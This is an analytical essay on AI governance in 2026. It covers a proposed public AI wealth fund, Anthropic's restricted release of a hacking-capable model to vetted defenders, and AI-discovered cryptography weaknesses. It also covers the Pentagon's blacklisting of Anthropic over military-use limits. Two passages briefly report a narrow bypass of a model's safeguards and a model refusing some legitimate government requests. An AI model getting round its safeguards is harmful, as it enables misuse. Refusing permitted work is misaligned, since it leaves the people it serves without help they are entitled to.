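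Neither fund runs any companies. Each spreads its money across many investments, so the failure of one industry would hurt the fund but not ruin it. Sanders's fund would own half of each of a few companies, all in the same industry.

DeHaven objects that Norway and Alaska saved income from resources their governments already owned or controlled, while Sanders would take shares from private owners. Sanders replies that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, songs, conversations and computer code, which he calls a public resource more valuable than oil. This reply has some force against a company that trained on everyone's writing, but less against a robot maker. The bill also wouldn't pay novelists whose books trained a model any more than it would pay anyone else.

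### Seven appointees in place of a few companies

The commission would hold half the votes in every large American AI company, which is more authority over the industry than any one company has now. Under the bill, the Senate majority leader would draw up the lists of nominees for four of the seven seats, including the chair, and the House speaker would draw up the lists for the other three. Sanders's office describes the nominees as coming from a bipartisan list, but the minority party's senior committee members would only have a right to be consulted, on five of the seven lists.

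The bill would let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Eleven days after Sanders introduced it, the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The same day, the Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer give such protection to members of commissions that wield executive power.

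The ruling might not apply to the new commission, because casting shareholder votes is not a typical executive power. But the commission would carry out Congress's goals at private companies, and it would have no long history to support an exemption. If the ruling does apply, a president could dismiss any commissioner who voted against his wishes. This is a serious defect in the bill for anyone who fears that AI will help a leader seize power.

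Congress could reduce one party's control of the AI commission by requiring a supermajority for its decisions, an option the Congressional Research Service suggests for such bodies. With a threshold of five votes out of seven, the largest party's four members could not act alone. The commission could also find it hard to act at all, which would benefit a company that wanted to avoid its interference.

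The bill would at least make the commissioners somewhat accountable. They would have to publish their votes every quarter, and voters can punish the politicians who choose them, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can vote out its founders. But people could do little about any particular decision. The bill protects the fund's directors, and boards that act with them, from legal challenges for putting its public goals ahead of profit. This frees them to act for workers but also makes it harder to contest what they do in workers' name.

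### Owner and regulator

DeHaven argued that the federal government cannot stay neutral toward AI companies if it owns them, since it already "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them." If a new safety rule delayed several models and AI shares fell by 10 per cent, the Sanders fund would lose $700 billion and the maximum payment would drop by about $103 a person. Voters who liked the rule in principle might object to it when the smaller cheque arrived.

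Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) raises the same concern as Sanders about concentrated wealth but makes a similar objection, that public ownership entangles companies' profits and valuations with the public interest. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) argues from the other side of politics that the government would have a reason to keep the companies from failing. The bill bans using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still pay for one with taxes.

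*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of government stakes overlook the civic benefits. A simpler reply is that governments already depend on AI companies' success through tax revenue and pension funds. A tax on profits would also give the state an interest in those profits. Still, a yearly cheque tied to share prices would make that interest much more visible to voters, and the effect would be strongest under the Sanders bill because its stake is ten times the size of the one Altman proposed.

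The commission would also own a half stake in companies that are supposed to compete. The bill forbids it to vote in ways that coordinate how they compete. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this, since the fund's directors would pursue the same goals at every company. The ban could also defeat one of Sanders's purposes, letting the public slow AI down. If the commission delayed a risky model at only one lab, a rival might release a similar one, but delaying both might break the law.

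### Losses and the Constitution

Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the loss, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, so it could not lose money it had put in, but it could still lose money it relied on. If Congress had used the fund to pay for child care, a crash would force it to cut child care, raise taxes or borrow, perhaps during a recession, when families needed the help most.

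Some members of the public would lose at first. Sanders notes that public pension funds own hundreds of billions of dollars in company stock. A teachers' pension fund that owned 1 per cent of a chipmaker would be left with half a per cent, and a teacher near retirement might reasonably ask whether $1,000 a year made up for the loss. Most Americans own few shares or none, so most would probably still gain overall if the dividends arrived.

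Shareholders would almost certainly sue, and Particle News reports that legal experts expect a constitutional challenge. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In 2015 the Supreme Court applied this to a programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, and requiring a company to hand over half its shares looks rather similar. If the government had to compensate shareholders in full, it would have to pay the fund's entire value of $7 trillion.

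The bill's best legal defense is that it is a tax, and Congress does not have to compensate people for taxes. Sanders wrote it as an excise tax on AI activity, which also helps avoid the Constitution's requirement that "direct" taxes be divided among the states by population. But the amount depends on who owns the company, not on what it does, so a court might not accept that label. A voluntary donation of shares would avoid both the compensation and apportionment problems.

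### What the companies would get in return

Donating a stake also raises suspicions about a company's motives. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. One investor in both companies told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a political move to win favour with the administration. The offer became public while the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its strongest models widely.

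The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because Altman had been making the case for more than a year. A company can also want both to share its gains and to have allies in government. But the terms of the deal matter more than the company's motives. A lab that gave away $42.6 billion in shares in return for lighter regulation could easily gain more than it gave up, while the public would have traded some of its existing legal control for a small right to income. Congress could reduce that risk by barring whoever manages the shares from decisions about releases and contracts.

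### What Americans told pollsters

The polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about the Sanders plan on 18 and 19 June 2026. Reports such as *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) spread the results widely in July. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) names no outside sponsor. The question described a law that would make AI companies hand over half of their shares to a publicly owned fund. Respondents could support or oppose this, strongly or somewhat, but could not answer that they were unsure.

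In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), half the sample read that "a Senator" had proposed a public stake in AI companies, and 69 per cent of them supported it. The other half read Sanders's name instead, and 64 per cent supported it. That gap is small enough to be due to chance. Among Republicans, support was 59 per cent without his name and 48 per cent with it.

The poll's wording left out the commission, the voting rights and the effect on existing shareholders, so it is better evidence that people want a share of AI's wealth than that they want the government on company boards. Other polls support this reading. Opinion Today (2026) noted in July that a CNBC survey had found voters wary of government ownership in companies. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* found that most groups preferred cash from a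 tax on AI profits, though the youngest adults leaned towards ownership and similar measures.

Many Americans want public control over AI but do not seem to think it requires owning shares. In the same Verasight survey, 81 per cent supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system it found to pose a risk.

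## Restricted release: who gets the strongest models first

Most people in Verasight's survey wanted government to have the power to block risky AI systems. A government with that power would still have to decide what to do about models that can be dangerous or valuable depending on who uses them. In 2026 AI companies made that decision themselves, by letting selected organisations use such models first.

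In 2019, OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, because it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news. Two graduate students built their own copy of the largest version before OpenAI published it. In a staged release like this one, everyone gets access to each version at the same time, whereas a restricted release gives the full model to some users and withholds it from the rest. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview as a restricted release, which *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called a departure from how companies had previously released closed frontier models.

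### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside partners that would use the model. Seven were large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom. The others were the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* lists the Pentagon among the participants.

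The partners were to look for and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source code. They could also test their own systems by attacking them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output.

The April announcement explained why these organisations mattered but not how they were chosen. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which added about 150 organisations on 2 June, was a little more specific. A successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new organisations came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations. Each had to meet Anthropic's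 security requirements before getting access.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the capability | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 named partners and more than 40 others | Finding and repairing flaws |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | Anthropic's security requirements |
| By 12 June | Ordinary customers, through a model called Fable 5 | Safeguards limit its use for hacking |
| 6 October | Security teams that apply and qualify | Three tiers of access |
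| By December | Vetted security teams and life scientists | Separate verification programmes |

Price has become less of an obstacle over the same period. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists starting prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens for the latest version, about a third of the first version's prices.

### Why defenders go first

A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software is useful to both attackers and defenders. An attacker can exploit a flaw immediately, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and get every user to install it. If both get the model on the same day, the attacker has weeks to act. Early access is meant to give the defender time to fix the flaw before an attacker can use the model to find it.

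The head start is limited because other developers catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and thought some might release them without safeguards. In August, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

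In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

Repairs were much slower, at least in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and estimated that about 3,900 of the serious flaws it had found were genuine. It had reported 530 to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Even if they made all 75 repairs in the six weeks since the launch, they would need about six years to repair 3,900 at that pace.

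The pace of repairs should improve. Most of the 530 reports were recent, Anthropic probably missed some repairs in its count, and Mythos Preview can write repairs itself. But several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. They needed more people to check and repair code, so a longer head start would help them only if someone also paid for that work.

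### What the company decides

Anthropic chose the participants, and therefore which hospitals, banks and countries could prepare first. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the eleven named partners. Competing banks had no right to the same access, and neither did security firms that compete with CrowdStrike.

Allocating scarce places by the number of people an attack could affect is sensible, because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. A small clinic benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, even if nobody there has heard of Mythos. It benefits much less if it keeps its patient records in a local supplier's program that nobody has scanned.

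The same measure disadvantages small countries. An attack that shut down every bank and hospital in Estonia would directly affect about 1.4 million people. Anthropic did not present 100 million as a minimum, but any ranking by the number of people affected would place Estonia's national systems far below a popular phone app. The company's staff made a political judgment when they decided how to weigh a disaster for one whole country against a smaller loss to many people elsewhere.

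Anthropic also had business ties with some of the companies it chose, including Amazon and Google, which both help to finance it. Those two run a large share of the world's computing, so almost any sensible list would include them. I know of no evidence that Anthropic favoured them for their money, but no auditor was responsible for checking.

Anthropic also decided when to release a similar model to the public. On 2 June it wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. By 12 June it had released Fable 5 with safeguards it called substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. Government and private testers helped look for weaknesses, but Anthropic judged when the safeguards were good enough.

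At first even the partners' findings were hard for outsiders to get, because partners had signed confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic says they had asked for. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reported that Anthropic relaxed the terms in May so that partners could share flaws and advice with other companies and the public. This probably helped organisations outside the programme more than adding a few dozen places would have.

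### The cryptography findings

Later in the year, the labs had to decide who should know about weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments and private messages secure. A software maker can usually repair an ordinary flaw in its product, but a weakness in a widely used encryption method affects thousands of products at once, and replacing the method can take years.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in July how Mythos Preview had helped to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a simplified version of a common cipher. These first findings were easy to publish because neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in a comment that Willison (2026) reposted, thought the timing was nearly ideal because the world was just choosing its next generation of encryption.

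Other findings stayed secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking to the US government since the summer. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

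The public learned of this on 2 December, when the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The offices said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods but did not say that anyone had weakened them (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Cryptocurrencies plunged that week and shares in cybersecurity companies soared (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

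Accounts differ on what the NSA asked of the labs. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration requested a pause, and says it is unclear whether all the labs complied. On 8 December the NSA pushed back against such reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

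The labs' joint statement of 5 December mentions no request and announces no pause. In it, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say that they found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also made several commitments:

- They have restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.
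- They are strengthening safeguards so that their models, including internal ones, do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.
- They will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

Federal agencies have until 2030 to make the main part of that move for their most important systems. The labs know which methods are weak and can replace those first. A bank in Brazil has only the general advice to hurry, and the statement mentions no government except the United States'. The NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Delay matters even if nobody can break the encryption yet, because new encryption will not protect data that has already been copied.

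### Careful disclosure or slower research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that people who find a dangerous weakness should withhold the details while others assess and repair it (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

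The joint statement cites her in support of the labs' position and supplies some evidence for it. If two companies found weaknesses separately within months, a third could too. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials worried instead that China might steal the work. That risk arises only if a lab has done the research.

How much a pause would achieve depends on how far behind the nearest foreign rival is and how long it takes to replace the weak methods. Suppose the rival is a year behind and replacement takes four years. A pause that stops theft but not the rival's own research would gain at most one of those four years, and would leave American defenders knowing less about what to replace first. If the rival were five years behind, the same pause could protect the whole transition. The best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones, which supports Goldwasser's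 view, although the gap may be different in one particular branch of mathematics.

### How software companies disclose flaws

Security researchers have long had to decide whom to tell about a dangerous flaw. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, they tell the software's maker privately, then publish after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available, which gives users time to install it. The deadline stops a maker from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely by doing nothing. Anthropic follows this practice for flaws its models find.

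Intermediaries help when researchers and software makers don't trust each other or when many makers are involved. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, founded in 1988. Researchers can report a flaw there if a company ignores them, and the center normally publishes it after 45 days, whether or not it has been fixed. Anthropic also pays for independent checks of the flaws it finds in open-source software. Six outside security firms confirm most of the serious ones before maintainers are told.

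Options for appeal are limited. A company that thinks a reported flaw is not real can dispute its entry in CVE, the international catalogue of software flaws, and appeal to a higher body within the programme. No court or regulator enforces most of this, and a researcher who ignores the convention usually suffers only a loss of reputation.

| | Software flaws | Access to a restricted model |
|---|---|---|
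| Deadline | Usually 90 days | None for widening access |
| Intermediary | Coordination centres and outside reviewers | None that chooses the users |
| Appeal | To a coordinator or the CVE programme | None in the Glasswing announcements |

In April, Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, and it published its first results after 45. It also suggested that an independent body, with members from government and business, might eventually be the best place for such work, but in October it enlarged its own verification programme instead. It came closer to the software model with its findings on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum methods, which it showed to the US government and a review group of outside cryptographers before publishing them on 30 November.

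Coordinated disclosure has never fully solved the problem of who hears first. In 2017 researchers found the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in most modern processors. Intel and other chipmakers spent about seven months preparing fixes with a few large companies. Smaller cloud providers learned of the flaws from the press, and Intel later told Congress that it had not informed the government's cybersecurity officials before the news came out. Secrecy gave the large companies time to protect most users, but the smaller ones had to catch up after the flaws were public.

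### What governments can do

Government testing institutes have expertise but little formal authority over releases. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models that companies give them. The British institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. It can publish its findings, but it has no legal power to stop a release or add a hospital to a list of users.

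On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. The order relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation and says developers must now consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

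Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company understood that someone had found a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that other public models could find the same minor flaws. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government later approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations.

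Less visible controls may matter more. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He considers this "smart, proactive thinking", and it may well be, since publishing the reasons could reveal the danger. But a company that objects has no public procedure for doing so, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials blocked a model for safety reasons.

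In September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These auditors could check whether a lab follows its own access rules, but they would work for the lab, not for the organisations it turned down.

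### Should the lab choose?

The main arguments for letting the lab choose who gets access are speed and knowledge. Anthropic knew what Mythos Preview could do before anyone else, and some partners were using it weeks before the public announcement. A public agency would have needed staff who could evaluate the model, and applicants would have lobbied the agency. The June order also shows that a government may choose by nationality, which is a poor guide to who runs important software.

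Rivals provide a limited check. Critics of the concentration argument expected a rival to catch up within months, and one did. Five months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would release Astra broadly but at first reserve its strongest cyber capabilities for trusted testers. An organisation that Anthropic refused could therefore try OpenAI, but it would be asking another company under similar pressure to limit access.

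Being left out can also leave an organisation exposed to attack. A water company that never had early access still has its old defences when attackers get a comparable model. Anthropic said in June, when it had admitted about 200 organisations, that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Many small organisations couldn't have done much with the model because they have nobody to fix the flaws it finds. They would gain more from shared repair teams, or from suppliers that install fixes for them.

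The lab and an independent body could share the selection of participants without much delay. The lab would set the security requirements, and the independent body would publish the criteria for choosing among applicants that meet them, reserve some places for small countries and review refusals within a week or two. Governments outside the United States would have reason to fund the body. It would still need American permission, because an export order could cut off a hospital in Nairobi the day after the hospital won its appeal.

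## The Pentagon and Anthropic: who sets the limits on military use

The export order of June 2026 was the US government's second drastic action against Anthropic that year. The first began as a disagreement over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows, but Anthropic would not permit its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks its targets without a human decision. When the talks failed, the government did much more than cancel a contract, and two courts have since disagreed about whether it was entitled to do so.

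### A contract with two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies started using Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of what happened next.

Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but the terms always ruled out the two disputed uses. Anthropic had formal authority over those two uses, but it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The Pentagon therefore had most of the real authority over them.

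In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, a government analyst can buy phone location records from a data broker, but she would need years to work out the daily movements of a million people from them. An AI system might do it in an afternoon. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

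### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

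Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The government responded in three steps:

1. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out.
2. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
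3. On 3 March, Hegseth signed formal designations under two procurement laws. Anthropic received notice the next day.

The order to contractors was the most dangerous of these measures for Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which help finance Anthropic and supply it with computing power, both sell to the Pentagon. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have made them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic could afford to lose a contract worth at most $200 million, but it estimated that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, and one of its partners switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

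The negotiations had not quite ended. On the morning of 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier he had written the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. One case went to Judge Lin in San Francisco, and the other went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that the two laws are separate statutory authorities.

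| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decided | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 |
| Law | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Section 4713, from a 2018 supply chain act |
| Whose sabotage the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

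### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

The government argued that it would have done the same without the publicity, because Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term created the risk. Lin didn't believe this. The two limits had been in place for two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. The punishment came the day after Amodei's statement. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through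 the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

Lin also decided that section 3252 did not apply to Anthropic. The section concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. According to Lawfare, Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified networks. Lin read it as covering covert attacks, not a supplier arguing openly about its contract.

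The government's technical case had also weakened. Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon tests each version before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

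The procedure was also faulty. Hegseth was required to consider less intrusive measures, but Lin found no sign that he did. The Pentagon's own rules required its under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael assessed it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government acted on the allegations before the company had a chance to answer them, and Lin held that this violated Anthropic's right to due process.

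She struck down the designation, along with Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government admitted had no legal basis. She also stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's ban, but rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The Pentagon can still end its contracts with Anthropic by ordinary means and choose another supplier.

### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

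The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, refusing in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon gets vital technology during a war.

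Under the 2018 act, the court can overturn a designation that is arbitrary, breaks the law or the Constitution, or lacks substantial support in the record. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk that the act covers (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained AI models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted that the matter was urgent enough for Hegseth to exclude Anthropic before hearing from it.

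Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that Anthropic did not meet the act's definition of a supply chain risk.

Katsas's worry applies even if Anthropic has no remote off switch, since a model can refuse a request because of how its developer trained it. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. An officer relying on Claude in combat would have good reason to worry about a similar refusal.

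The possibility that Claude will behave unpredictably is a strong reason not to buy it for combat but a weaker one for calling Anthropic a supply chain risk, because any AI model may behave unpredictably. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If that is enough to justify the label, a defence secretary could exclude almost any AI company he distrusts. The technology trade association CCIA makes a similar complaint about the uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words point to other threats.

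The two courts could both be right about the definitions, since the 2018 act does not require an adversary. Their answers on retaliation are much harder to reconcile, because Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, after the same quarrel, and presumably for the same reasons. Just Security sensibly proposes that courts defer to a military judgment that Claude is unsuitable for sensitive work, but not when officials use a security label to punish a company for its public advocacy.

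### What is in force

The designation under the 2018 act still stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, including those that contractors supply. Lin's ruling blocks the other designation, the presidential ban, and the order to contractors. A company that builds aircraft for the Air Force can therefore use Claude in its airline business.

The government had already partly retreated from Hegseth's post. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department told Lin's court that, under the section 3252 designation, contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even as a tool to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

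On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it will probably grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government appealed against the temporary order Lin issued in March, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

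### An elected government or a supplier

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The accusation was exaggerated, but the argument behind it is serious. Voters can remove a president who misuses force, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic.

Soldiers also need to know in advance what their equipment will do. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Lin saw this as an offer of flexibility and found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operations. But a commander with drones 30 seconds away cannot wait for the company to answer.

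Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the government's case more carefully than Hegseth did. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier that the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to insist on its terms and buy elsewhere if it can't get them, but it doesn't justify barring an aircraft maker from using Claude to answer its email.

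The argument for letting suppliers refuse rests partly on their knowledge of the product. A manufacturer that says its crane can lift no more than 20 tonnes is not taking over the builder's authority, and Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was largely the same kind of warning. The Pentagon could run its own tests and disagree, but Anthropic had relevant expertise because it had trained the model.

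The surveillance limit rests more on a moral judgment, and Anthropic has no special expertise there. Like any seller, it is free to decline work it thinks is wrong. That freedom is valuable because governments sometimes do legal things they should not do, and officials who need willing suppliers must first persuade someone outside the government. But it does not reliably protect the public. Anthropic chose the two limits itself and could drop them in its next contract, and the Americans whom the surveillance limit protects would have no right to object.

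### Did the refusal change anything?

A supplier's refusal keeps a government from doing something only if every other capable supplier refuses too. Suppose five labs could do the work and each has an 80 per cent chance of turning it down. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is

0.8⁵ = 0.33

so the government finds a willing supplier two times out of three. If the treatment of Anthropic frightens the labs and lowers each one's chance of refusing to 50 per cent, the chance that all five refuse falls to 3 per cent. Punishing one company can therefore be worthwhile for a government even if it never gets that company's product.

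OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting. Sam Altman said the agreement respected the same two principles. The contract language OpenAI published allowed "all lawful purposes" but barred its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than Anthropic's because the Pentagon can loosen it by changing its own policy. In a memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge of a competitor, but some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court.

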